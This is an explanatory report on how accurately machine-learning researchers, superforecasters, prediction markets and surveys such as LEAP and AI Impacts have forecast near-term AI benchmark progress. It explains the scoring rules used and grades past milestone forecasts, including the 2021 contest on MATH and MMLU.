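# How Well Machine-Learning Researchers, Superforecasters and Prediction Markets Forecast Near-Term AI Progress

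## Who the forecasters are and how their accuracy is measured

A near-term AI forecast is a numerical prediction about what AI systems will do within about the next three years, such as a 40% chance that a model wins a mathematics medal by a certain date, or a best guess that the top score on a coding test will be 60% at the end of the year. Machine-learning researchers, economists, professional forecasters, traders and hobbyists have all made such forecasts. Many of the deadlines have now passed, so we can compare those forecasts with what happened.

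How accurate forecasters appear depends a good deal on how accuracy is measured. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to improve people's forecasts, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with subject specialists and generalist forecasters. After the first questions came due, FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reported that both groups had given too little probability to the AI benchmark scores that came about, the generalists even less than the specialists. It also reported, however, that the two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions.

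### The forecasters

Machine-learning (ML) researchers, who publish or work in the field, have the most obvious claim to know where it is going. Survey organisers usually find them through their papers. For the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which FRI has surveyed roughly monthly since June 2025, FRI invited top-cited authors in AI and researchers who wrote the best-rated papers at leading conferences. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes this process. It also points out that earlier surveys, including the well-known ones of ML researchers by Grace and colleagues, paid people the same amount however accurate their answers turned out to be, so respondents had no financial reason to answer carefully.

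The term "domain experts" covers more than ML researchers. Of the 339 LEAP experts, 76 are computer scientists, 76 work in the AI industry, 68 are economists and 119 work on AI policy, many of them at think tanks. Some of the industry people do ML research, so ML researchers make up between 22% and 45% of the panel. More than half of the "AI experts" cited in a headline may therefore never have trained a model. This seems to matter less than one might expect for LEAP, since Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the four groups' forecasts, but the same may not hold for other panels.

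The people who responded to LEAP's invitation also differed from those invited. Among invitees, 14% had ties to Effective Altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk, compared with 28% of respondents. Staff of the top AI labs made up 18% of invitees but 8% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for both differences and got much the same results. But reweighting can't recover the answers of several panellists who skip questions on which they hold inside information, so the forecasts on those questions leave out some of the best-informed people on the panel.

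The name "superforecaster" comes from a tournament on forecasting world events that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, began in 2011. Kokotajlo (2019) gives a detailed history of the tournament in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. The Good Judgment Project, one of the competing teams, gave the name to its best performers. According to Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), it selected them only by their rank at the end of a season, which lasted about nine months and had over 100 questions. FRI counts people as superforecasters if they placed in the top 2% for accuracy in at least one year of that tournament or have a very strong record on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Neither criterion involves knowledge of AI. Good Judgment's *Forecasting Services* page describes the project's commercial successor, Good Judgment Inc,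 as a consulting firm that offers public and private clients early insight into world events.

Choosing forecasters by their record makes sense because past accuracy predicts later accuracy, given enough questions. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, a study of forecasting competitions, compared past results with psychometric traits as predictors of a person's later accuracy. The traits were useful when there were few results, but past performance became the stronger predictor as results accumulated. Selecting people this way cannot establish that skill at forecasting elections and wars carries over to neural networks.

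"Superforecaster" is a trademark of Good Judgment Inc, but people also use the word for anyone with a good forecasting record. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, first used it for forecasters who had done well in tournaments on the site Metaculus, then switched to "expert forecasters" after learning of the trademark. These forecasters may well be just as good as Good Judgment's, but they were selected differently, so "superforecasters" in two studies may not refer to the same population.

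Before the XPT, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, suspected that superforecasters would predict more accurately than specialists, because specialists tend to expect events that fit their own theories and are slow to notice when those theories fail. But they thought specialists would be better at identifying early signs that a long-run outcome was on its way. The XPT then put both groups in one tournament, and Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, call the two groups specialists and generalists.

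LEAP pays experts $166.67 per survey, superforecasters half that, and members of the public $8. FRI also offers prizes for well-argued written reasons, and for accuracy once questions resolve (are settled by the published rules). In the first three rounds, the median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey and the median superforecaster spent 90, so any comparison between these two groups partly reflects a difference in effort.

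Traders on a prediction market aren't recruited or paid a fee, and nobody needs to know who they are. They buy and sell contracts that pay, say, one dollar if an event happens, so a price of nine cents works as a forecast of 9%. A trader who thinks the true chance is 20% expects to make money by buying, which pushes the price up.

On a forecasting platform such as Metaculus, users submit probabilities instead of trading, and the site scores them and combines them into one aggregate forecast. Researchers call this a prediction poll. Unlike a trader in a prediction market, a confident user can't outweigh everyone else by staking more. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock preferred polls for their purposes because polls tend to do better than markets on questions that run for months or years, allow more freedom in scoring, and make it easier to identify good forecasters. Atanasov, Witkowski and Mellers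 (2024) later compared polls and markets made up of small groups of elite forecasters, which matters because a market of superforecasters is not equivalent to a market of strangers. For the tournament that Lu studied, Metaculus paid forecasters with good earlier results to set a human baseline.

Another group is people who follow AI closely. They read papers and model releases as they come out and publish their own predictions, often without belonging to a lab, a panel or a university. Because this group has no entry requirement, anyone who looks today for the close followers of 2021 will remember the ones who turned out to be right. A fair test therefore needs a list of forecasters and their predictions recorded before the outcomes were known.

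The comparison also includes trend lines and AI systems. A trend line extends the past rate of change. If the best score on a test rose by 15 points last year, it predicts a rise of 15 more next year. This takes almost no effort, so it is a natural minimum standard for the other forecasters. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) is a standing test of how well AI systems forecast. Its questions are generated automatically and are always about the future, so a model can't have seen the answers in its training data. To get forecasts from 12 language models, Lu gave each one a Metaculus question and summarised news articles from before the question closed, asked for a probability five times, and averaged the answers.

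### The questions

Most near-term AI questions are about one of four things: the best score on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for AI systems) by a given date; the date of a milestone, such as the year an AI system first reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad; an amount of money, such as a company's revenue; or whether a particular event will happen. LEAP's fourth survey covered AI research and development, the valuations and hiring of technology companies, and the building of very large data centres, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

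LEAP's first question, about FrontierMath, shows how much work it takes to make a forecast checkable. FrontierMath is a benchmark of original, unpublished mathematics problems that take specialists hours or days. FRI told panellists that the best model had solved 19% as of April 2025 and asked them to forecast the highest percentage any model would reach by the start of 2026, 2028 and 2031. Only the 2026 and 2028 forecasts are near-term in the sense used here. FRI named Epoch AI, the benchmark's developer, as the source for the answer. Under the question's rules, FRI would commission a run on the original problems if Epoch changed them, and could adjust or discard a result if the problems had leaked into the model's training data.

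Some questions still turn out to be ambiguous. Murphy and colleagues dropped one about AI in school classrooms because forecasters had read it in opposite ways. Other questions will never have an official figure to settle them. For these, LEAP plans to ask its own panellists for their best estimate of the truth when the question is due to resolve. This is a sensible fallback, but it makes the score less meaningful, because forecasters are then scored on predicting what the panel will believe, and panellists can share a mistake.

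### Calibration, bias and sharpness

A forecaster is calibrated if her stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 80% of the events she called 80% likely should have happened. If only 60% did, she was overconfident at that level.

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without being useful. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. These forecasts lack sharpness. Sharp forecasts give probabilities near 0 or 1, or narrow ranges for a quantity. A good forecaster is as sharp as possible while staying calibrated.

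Bias is a consistent miss in one direction. Suppose someone predicts benchmark scores of 40, 50 and 60, and the models get 55, 62 and 71. The predictions are all too low, by 15, 12 and 11 points, which suggests the forecaster expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. The direction of the misses is more informative than their average size, because a reader could use it to correct the next forecast. If equally large misses had fallen on both sides, the reader wouldn't know which way to adjust.

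Interval coverage measures calibration for forecasts given as ranges. If a forecaster gives 80% intervals, about 80% of the true values should fall inside them, with roughly 10% below and 10% above. If far fewer fall inside, the intervals were either too narrow or placed too high or too low. One can tell which by checking whether the misses fell mostly on one side.

### Scoring a yes/no forecast

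To rank forecasters one wants a single number. The most common is the Brier score. Write p for the probability that the forecaster gave to the event, and o for the outcome, with o = 1 if it happened and o = 0 if it didn't. Then

Brier score = (p − o)²

averaged over all the questions. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25. (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock use a version that is exactly twice as large and runs from 0 to 2, so a reader who compares scores between papers should check the scale first.)

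The log score takes the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened:

log score = ln(p) if the event happened, ln(1 − p) if it did not.

Zero is again perfect, and everything else is negative.

Both are proper scoring rules, meaning a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what she believes. Under the Brier score, if she believes the chance is q and reports p, her expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Any gap between p and q makes the score worse, so she should report q. For this to work in practice, prizes have to follow the scores fairly closely. Murphy and colleagues warn that a large prize for the top few can tempt people into extreme forecasts, since a gambler is more likely to finish first than a careful person.

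If q is the best probability that anyone could have given with the information available, the leftover term, q(1 − q), is the part of the score that skill cannot remove. It is larger when q is near 50% than when the outcome is nearly certain, so a Brier score of 0.12 on one set of questions may reflect less skill than 0.16 on another. Lu gives the same warning about comparing her models' scores with those in other studies.

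Suppose one forecaster gives an AI milestone a 2% chance, another gives it 9%, and it happens. Both forecasts look bad, and the table shows how much worse the 2% forecast scores, with a third forecaster at 0.1% for comparison.

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, it doesn't | Log, event happens | Log, it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 0.828 | 0.0081 | −2.41 | −0.094 |
| 2% | 0.960 | 0.0004 | −3.91 | −0.020 |
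| 0.1% | 0.998 | 0.000001 | −6.91 | −0.001 |

The 2% forecaster did about 16% worse than the 9% forecaster by the Brier score and about 62% worse by the log score. The 9% forecaster gave the actual outcome 4.5 times as much probability, so their log scores differ by the natural logarithm of 4.5, which is 1.50. The Brier score squares each forecast's distance from 1, and 2% and 9% are similarly far from 1. Lowering a forecast from 2% to 0.1% barely changes the Brier score, but the log score falls by another 3 points.

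Which scoring rule is better depends on what the forecasts are for. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend log scores for rare, high-stakes events, where the difference between one in a thousand and one in fifty is what matters. However, a forecaster who calls an event impossible gets a log score of minus infinity if it happens, and no later success can offset that. Under the Brier score, the same mistake loses her one point. For AI milestones that most people thought unlikely, the log score seems to measure what readers care about, but it is sensible to report both.

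One such event is evidence for the 9% forecast over the 2% forecast, by a likelihood ratio of 4.5 to 1, but it is too little to show that 9% was the right number. If the two forecasters had given the same pair of answers to a hundred similar questions, the 2% forecaster would have the better total Brier score as long as fewer than 5.5% of the events happened, and the better log score as long as fewer than about 4.7% did.

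### Scoring a range

A benchmark score or revenue figure can take many values, so a forecaster should give a range of possible values with probabilities. The simplest way to check such a forecast is to find the percentile at which the actual value fell. Suppose a forecaster's median for next year's top benchmark score is 50%, and she gives a 10% chance that it exceeds 70%. If the best model then scores 75%, the result is above her 90th percentile.

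A calibrated forecaster will be surprised that badly one time in ten, so one such miss doesn't show poor calibration. Over many questions, the percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100. If they cluster near the top, the forecaster tended to predict too little progress. If they cluster at both ends, her ranges were too narrow, and if they cluster around the 50th percentile, her ranges were too wide. This check separates bias from overconfidence, which an average score mixes together.

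Surveys rarely collect a whole distribution. LEAP typically elicits the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, which only lets one tell which of four bins the truth fell into. Half of the true values should fall between the outer two points. Murphy and colleagues score the three points with a rule that can penalize overestimates and underestimates differently. For the 25th percentile, the penalty is 0.75 for each unit the forecast was too high and 0.25 for each unit it was too low. If the forecaster says 40, her penalty is 7.5 if the truth is 30 and 2.5 if it is 50. With these weights, she minimizes her expected penalty by naming the value that she thinks the truth has a one-in-four chance of falling below. The weights are reversed for the 75th percentile and equal for the median.

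One way to summarize a group's forecasts is to draw a band from the median of everyone's 25th percentiles to the median of everyone's 75th percentiles. Murphy and colleagues caution that this band isn't an ordinary confidence interval, because it leaves out how much the forecasters disagree with each other. Mixing all the individual distributions into one wide distribution includes that disagreement, but it doesn't guarantee calibration either. Murphy and colleagues cite earlier statistical work in which mixing well-calibrated forecasts this way gave a miscalibrated result. Good coverage among individuals therefore doesn't guarantee good coverage for the aggregate, or the reverse.

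### Why a handful of AI questions cannot establish calibration

All of these measures need many questions, more than most people expect even when the questions are independent. Lu cites a calculation in which a forecaster with a good deal of random noise in his probabilities still beats a perfect forecaster in 24% of tournaments with 50 questions.

AI questions are much worse than that, because they aren't independent. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% intervals for the top scores on four benchmarks, and all four scores land above her range. For a calibrated forecaster, each such miss has a probability of 10%. If the four were independent, the chance of missing all of them would be 1 in 10,000, and it would be fair to call her badly calibrated. But the same few models set the records on all four benchmarks, and those models improved for the same reasons: more computing power, more money and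 better training methods. If the scores were perfectly correlated, she would miss all four or none, and the chance of missing all four would be 1 in 10. Her four misses may therefore come from a single mistake about the general pace of progress.

Statisticians express this as an effective sample size. Let n be the number of questions and r the average correlation between the forecast errors on any two of them. The average of n independent errors has a variance of s²/n, where s² is the variance of one error. With correlated errors the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r. The n questions are therefore worth as much as

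n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With n = 4 and r = 0.7 that is 4/3.1, or about 1.3. Adding more benchmarks barely helps, because the formula can never exceed 1/r. At r = 0.7 a thousand benchmarks are worth less than one and a half independent questions.

The correlation of 0.7 is an assumption. Too few AI questions have resolved to measure it well, and it surely differs between kinds of question. Results on two mathematics benchmarks are probably very highly correlated, but the share of American ride-hailing trips in driverless cars, which LEAP also covers, depends on city regulators and car fleets as well as AI progress. At r = 0.2, a hundred questions would be equivalent to nearly five independent ones, which is more than at 0.7 but still few. The superforecasters earned their name by forecasting over a hundred questions in a season, about world events that mostly had little to do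 with each other.

Comparisons between forecasters have the same problem. If AI progresses faster than most people expected, the most bullish forecasters will be the most accurate on every benchmark at once, which can look like several separate successes. Their accuracy might reflect insight or just a bullish temperament, and four benchmarks from the same year aren't enough to distinguish the two. Results from more years would gradually help, since each year provides some new evidence about the pace of progress. LEAP plans to repeat some of its questions annually to see how views change, and over time the repeats should test calibration better than any number of extra benchmarks in a single survey.

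## Surveys of machine-learning researchers

The longest series of repeated forecasts by ML researchers comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times. According to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, 352 people answered in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in December 2024. The results of the last round were published only in September 2026. Most of the questions stayed the same, so readers can see how far researchers' views moved and, for some milestones, how their predicted dates compare with what happened.

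### How the surveys work

The organisers invite people who have recently published at top venues. In 2016 and 2022 these were two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. For the 2023 round, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, added three more conferences and a journal. They reached 18,459 working email addresses, and 15% of those people responded. In a pilot, people offered $50 responded much more often than people offered nothing, so the organisers offered $50 to everyone. The response rate fell to 10% in the December 2024 round, with 2,052 responses to 19,874 invitations, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. The organisers then removed people they had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 responses.

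The 2023 list has 39 tasks, ranging from folding laundry to solving a famous open problem in mathematics, and 32 of them date from 2016. Each respondent gets only four, so each task receives about 250 estimates. Respondents estimate when a task will be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to, even if no lab does.

Every respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of them say how many years it will take for the probability that AI can do the task to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimate that probability for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. Grace and colleagues then fit a smooth curve, the cumulative gamma distribution, to each person's three points. The curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it usually passes near the points rather than exactly through them.

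The last step is to average the curves. If Fᵢ(t) is the probability that respondent i gives to the task being feasible within t years, the aggregate is

F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

and the published date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%. This is not the median researcher's answer. Suppose three researchers give a milestone a 90%, a 40% and a 20% chance by 2047. The average is 50%, so the published date is 2047, even though two of the three think the milestone probably won't have happened by then.

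The fixed-years format is poorly suited to near-term forecasting. A researcher who expects a task to be feasible in four years can only say that it is very likely within ten, and the probabilities for earlier years come from the fitted curve. Grace and colleagues report at least a 50% chance that AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028, but about half of the respondents whose answers produced that figure gave no probability for any year before 2033.

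### How the wording moves the dates

The two formats produce different forecasts, even though they are two ways of describing the same curve. The surveys' main long-range question is about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023, respondents given fixed probabilities put the 50% point in 2040, while those given fixed years put it in 2057. Earlier rounds showed the same pattern. Grace and colleagues say they don't know which format is more accurate, so they weight the two equally, which produces the well-known estimate of 2047.

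A second comparison gives a much larger gap. The organisers asked some respondents when machines could do every task "better and more cheaply", and asked others the same about every occupation. The table's dates come from Grace and colleagues for the first three rounds and from Portfolio for the fourth.

| Round | 50% chance: every task | 50% chance: every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
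| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, or come very close. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes on AI, points out in *AI Impacts Survey* that "every task" is also a very high bar, because it covers physical as well as intellectual work. If anything, one would expect the date for tasks to be later than the date for occupations.

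Grace and colleagues offer several possible explanations and don't claim to know which is right. Only the tasks question told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. Some people may have thought about when employers would actually adopt the machines, although the wording told them not to. The occupations question also came after a warm-up, in which respondents dated the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers and then named a job they thought would be among the last to go. It seems plausible that thinking about the hardest case pushes the date back. (The most popular category for that last job was "Computer and Mathematical", so ML researchers were often naming work much like their own.)

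Whatever the cause of the gap, no arrival date could be close to both 2042 and 2098. Either date, if quoted as what researchers believe, partly reflects how the question was worded. Laypeople can be far more sensitive to wording. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was put. Researchers are used to numbers and know the subject, which may protect them somewhat, but their two dates are still 56 years apart.

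### How far the dates moved between rounds

The forecast date for machines being able to do every task moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, and another five years earlier by December 2024. (AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* first gave the 2022 figure as 2059, and small corrections to the code later changed it to 2060.) The 13-year shift came over fourteen months in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 were launched.

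Forecasts for concrete tasks changed much less over the same fourteen months than the forecast for all tasks together. Among the 32 tasks in both rounds, the forecast date became earlier for 21 and later for 11, and the average shift was one year. The two results are less inconsistent than they look, because a change of view about the speed of progress has a larger effect on distant dates. A researcher who decides that the field is moving a third faster than she thought will shorten a six-year forecast by a year and a half, and a 38-year forecast by more than nine years.

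These revisions are weak evidence that the earlier rounds were biased toward expecting too little progress. If forecasters use all the evidence they have, their later revisions should be hard to predict, but the surveys' headline date has moved earlier all three times. However, if earlier and later moves were equally likely, three moves in a row would all be earlier one time in eight, and only one of these three was large.

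Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) report a separate survey from 2019 in *Forecasting AI Progress*. They contacted all 2,652 researchers who had published at the 2018 ICML and NeurIPS conferences, as well as people who had answered the 2016 survey. The new respondents gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, almost the same date as in the AI Impacts surveys before and after it. The returning respondents had moved their date from 2062 to 2076, although there were too few of them for the change to be statistically significant. Forecasts for several near-term milestones had become earlier, even though the date for human-level machine intelligence had not.

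### How the milestone forecasts turned out

The 2016 round is the best one to grade because its forecasts are the oldest. Five of the six forecasts in the next table come from the original paper on that round, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), and the sixth comes from the 2023 round.

| Milestone | Year forecast at 50% | Strongest claim to have met it |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | about 2020 | Pluribus, July 2019 |
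| Beat the best StarCraft II players half the time | 2022 | AlphaStar, October 2019 (disputed) |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | about 2022 | none by the forecast date |
| Write simple Python programs such as a sorting routine | about 2024 | Codex, 2021 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | 2026 | GPT-4, March 2023 |
| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | 2050 (2023 round) | news reports, by September 2026 (disputed) |

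These questions have no resolution rules or official judge, so someone has to decide whether a result meets the description. For poker, the judges were the program's own developers at Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook, who had Pluribus play top professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em and reported that it won. The World Series of Poker has a different format, a tournament with thousands of entrants, but most people would probably accept the result. If it counts, the predicted date was about half a year too late.

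The StarCraft forecast is harder to judge. DeepMind reported that AlphaStar, its program for this strategy game, had reached the top league and ranked above 99.8% of active players. The milestone requires beating the very best players half the time, given only video of the screen. AlphaStar got its information through a software interface, and ranking above 99.8% of players does not show that it could match the best. On a generous reading of the milestone, researchers were three years too pessimistic, but on a strict reading AlphaStar did not meet it, and their forecast of 2022 may have been too early.

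OpenAI's Codex wrote short Python functions from plain descriptions in 2021, about three years ahead of the forecast. Only 29% of its first attempts on OpenAI's own test were correct, so one could reasonably date the milestone a year or two later, which would still be early or on time. The best evidence for the essay milestone is OpenAI's report that GPT-4 received the top mark on the Advanced Placement exam in US history, an optional college-level exam for American high-school students that includes essays. That was also about three years early. But OpenAI arranged the marking itself, and the milestone also requires the essay to pass plagiarism detectors, which meant something different in 2016 than it does now.

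The forecast for folding laundry seems to have been too early. In 2016, researchers gave even odds that a robot could fold laundry as well as a shop employee by about 2022, but in 2023 the survey's respondents still expected this to happen within the next ten years. The 2016 forecast can be defended by arguing that a well-funded lab could have built such a robot but didn't try. The same defence is always available, because the definition of "feasible" ignores whether anyone tries. Too-early forecasts are therefore much harder to identify than too-late ones, since a success proves that a task was feasible, while the lack of one is only weak evidence that it wasn't.

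The mathematics forecast may turn out to be the least accurate of all. In 2023 researchers predicted that AI would solve a long-standing open problem in 27 years, later than any other milestone on the list. Less than three years later, the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) mentioned in passing that people were already using AI to answer mathematical problems that had stood for decades. To meet the milestone, a system has to solve the problem without further human input, and the problem has to be of roughly the same standing as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. The article's brief mention is not enough to show whether either condition was met. If mathematicians come to agree that an AI system had met both by 2026, the forecast will have been about 24 years too late.

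Other milestones are too vague to grade. The 2016 respondents expected AI to translate about as well as an untrained bilingual person by 2024, for "most types of text" and most popular languages. The survey did not specify the texts, the languages or the judges, so one can argue either that AI reached this milestone well before 2024 or that it still falls short in some languages.

Judged on the 2016 forecasts alone, the researchers did reasonably well, though they tended somewhat to expect too little from software and too much from robots. About half of all milestones should arrive before their 50% dates, so an early arrival isn't a mistake in itself. An arrival three years early is an ordinary error for a forecast of eight or ten years, and the poker forecast was very good. The main evidence of a serious bias is in mathematics, where the outcome is still open to dispute.

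Grading from memory also introduces bias, because famous successes are easier to recall than milestones nobody reached, which don't make the news. Any short list will therefore tend to make the researchers look too cautious. A proper test would grade all 32 of the original tasks, preferably with judges who hadn't seen the forecasts. Even those would count as fewer than 32 independent questions, since large language models were behind the progress in code, essays and mathematics alike.

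The first date in one of the long-range forecasts has also passed. The 2016 aggregate gave a 10% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2025, and this didn't happen. The Brier penalty is only 0.01, but this is almost no evidence of the researchers' accuracy, because forecasts of 1% or 20% would also have scored well. The 2023 round has a similar forecast of 10% by 2027. Its even-odds forecasts for 2028, which include fine-tuning a language model and writing a song that listeners can't tell from a hit artist's new one, should be more informative.

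### Who answers

Researchers who answer the surveys may differ from those who don't. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that the surveys may over-represent people optimistic about the field's potential. Grace and colleagues kept their invitations vague to avoid attracting people with strong views, and they found no response bias large enough to matter much. But they could check only observable characteristics, such as where people worked, and not the opinions of people who never replied.

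In 2023, respondents who had done their undergraduate degrees in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than everyone else, so a change in who responds could move the headline date by years even if no one changed their mind. Neither citation counts nor years in the field had a significant effect on the date. This is some evidence against the idea that researchers with deeper expertise in ML forecast differently, although it doesn't show whose forecasts are more accurate.

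The most important gap in the sample is probably the staff of the leading AI companies. Portfolio reports AI Impacts' view that the 2024 sample under-represents them because their employers publish less and less at the venues from which the organisers draw names. These staff see new models months before anyone else, which is a bigger advantage in forecasting next year than in forecasting 2042. The delay in publication makes the survey even less useful as a current forecast, since the December 2024 answers were about 21 months old when they appeared.

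Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI but not, as far as they know, unusually good at forecasting. The surveys also make it hard to identify any who are. A respondent dates only four of the 39 tasks, some of them decades away, which leaves too few checkable forecasts to tell skill from luck. The organisers therefore can't follow the Good Judgment Project in giving more weight to people who have been right before.

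## The MATH and MMLU forecasting contest of 2021 to 2023

Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning at Berkeley, ran a contest that, unlike the AI Impacts surveys, rewarded accuracy and had rules for settling the answers. In August 2021 his research group commissioned forecasts of the best score that any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000 split across the four dates, with more for the later ones.

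Two of the benchmarks came from Steinhardt's own group. MATH consists of problems from high-school mathematics competitions, which the system must answer without a list of options. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, from high-school to professional level. The other two benchmarks test vision. Something Something v2 measures how well a system recognizes actions in videos, and adversarial CIFAR-10 measures its robustness, meaning how often it still classifies an image correctly after someone has altered the image to fool it.

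Steinhardt recruited forecasters through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts, and 60 to 70 took part. Ajeya and Piper (2023), in *Language models surprised us*, call them superforecasters, but Good Judgment had not selected them, and the questions seem to have been open to anyone who signed up. The contest's results are therefore weak evidence about superforecasters in the strict sense. Ajeya and Piper add that the foundation Open Philanthropy paid for the contest. Open Philanthropy's *Hypermind — AI Forecasting* lists a $147,180 contract from March 2021, which is probably the one that funded the contest, although the page doesn't mention Steinhardt.

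### The first year

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Miss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 too low |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10.4 too low |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | 2.3 too low |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | 3.8 too high |

The results on MATH and MMLU were both above the forecasters' 90% intervals, far into the upper tail. If the four questions were independent, a calibrated forecaster would miss two or more such intervals about 5% of the time. The questions aren't independent, so the true probability is higher, but the 5% figure also ignores how far outside the intervals the results were. According to Ajeya and Piper, the forecasters had thought it extremely unlikely that any model would exceed 20% on MATH.

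Progress on robustness was slower than forecast. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying because it suggested that AI systems were becoming more capable faster than they were becoming safe. One benchmark is weak evidence for that, especially since the result was only four points below the forecast and within the range the forecasters thought plausible. The result is more useful as evidence about the forecasters, because it shows that they didn't underestimate progress on every benchmark.

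The record on MATH came from Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical and technical writing. Steinhardt says it appeared on the day the questions resolved, while Ajeya and Piper date it one day earlier. The best previously published score was about 7%, unchanged since the contest began. The Minerva paper also mentions an unpublished result of about 20%, but the rules counted only published results. If Google had waited until July, the question would have resolved at about 7%, below the forecast of 12.7%.

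This makes the size of the 2022 miss on MATH partly an accident of timing. But a delay to Minerva would only have postponed a large miss until 2023, because the forecasts were 21% for June 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. Minerva almost reached the 2025 figure three years early. The timing did not affect the miss on MMLU. DeepMind's Gopher had already beaten the June 2022 forecast by scoring 60% in December 2021, and its successor Chinchilla scored 67.5% in March 2022.

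A jump this large had precedents. On LAMBADA, an older language benchmark, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the paper that introduced it. Hardly anyone had tried to do well on MATH in 2021, so forecasters had good reason to give a wide distribution, even with a low median. But "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" had reported that accuracy rose very slowly as models grew, and that substantial progress would need better algorithms. A forecaster who believed this would have expected little progress within a year.

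### Whether the forecasters were to blame

A result in the far tail of a forecast can mean that something surprising happened or that the forecasters did poorly. Steinhardt raised three reasons to suspect poor forecasting. The prizes were small, averaging about $80 per person for each benchmark, or $20 for each date. The forecasters may have lacked skill or been used to questions about geopolitics. Hypermind's interface also capped the width of the distributions people could enter on some questions, which would make their intervals too narrow.

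Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a good general record, published his own entries in 2021 and complained about the cap. He asked readers to focus mainly on his medians, because he wanted to make all his distributions substantially wider but the interface prevented it. He also expected slower progress than the crowd on every question about its speed, and thought Steinhardt was deferring to the crowd too much.

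After the results came in, Lifland estimated the cap's effect on his forecasts. He gave a 40% chance that the MMLU result would have fallen inside his 90% interval if the interface had been freer. On MATH, he hadn't used the full width that Hypermind allowed, and he was 90% sure that the result would have been above his 95th percentile anyway. The cap therefore plausibly explains part of the MMLU miss, but probably not the MATH miss. It also can't explain the low medians, since it limited only how widely people could spread their forecasts around them.

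Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a forecasting group he chose for its good record and interest in AI. Its members worked at a high hourly rate and entered their forecast in Elicit, a tool that let them draw any distribution they liked. None of the three excuses applies to them. They forecast MATH performance in 2026 and gave roughly a 25% chance that it would exceed 50.3%, the score Google's Minerva reached four years earlier, in 2022. They didn't forecast 2022, but 50.3% would presumably have been much further into the tail for that year.

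This is the best evidence that progress on MATH was hard to foresee in 2021. *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (Steinhardt, 2022), a workshop abstract, describes that progress as much faster than predicted, and the Samotsvety forecast suggests that forecasters would still have underestimated it with better pay and software.

### Forecasting again after Minerva

In 2021 the Hypermind crowd expected 21% on MATH by June 2023. Minerva's release led it to raise that forecast, and by mid-July 2022 its median for the same date was 64.1%. Metaculus opened a parallel question, *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022), on 4 July 2022, a few days after Minerva appeared, so all 60 forecasters listed there made their forecasts after the jump in performance was public.

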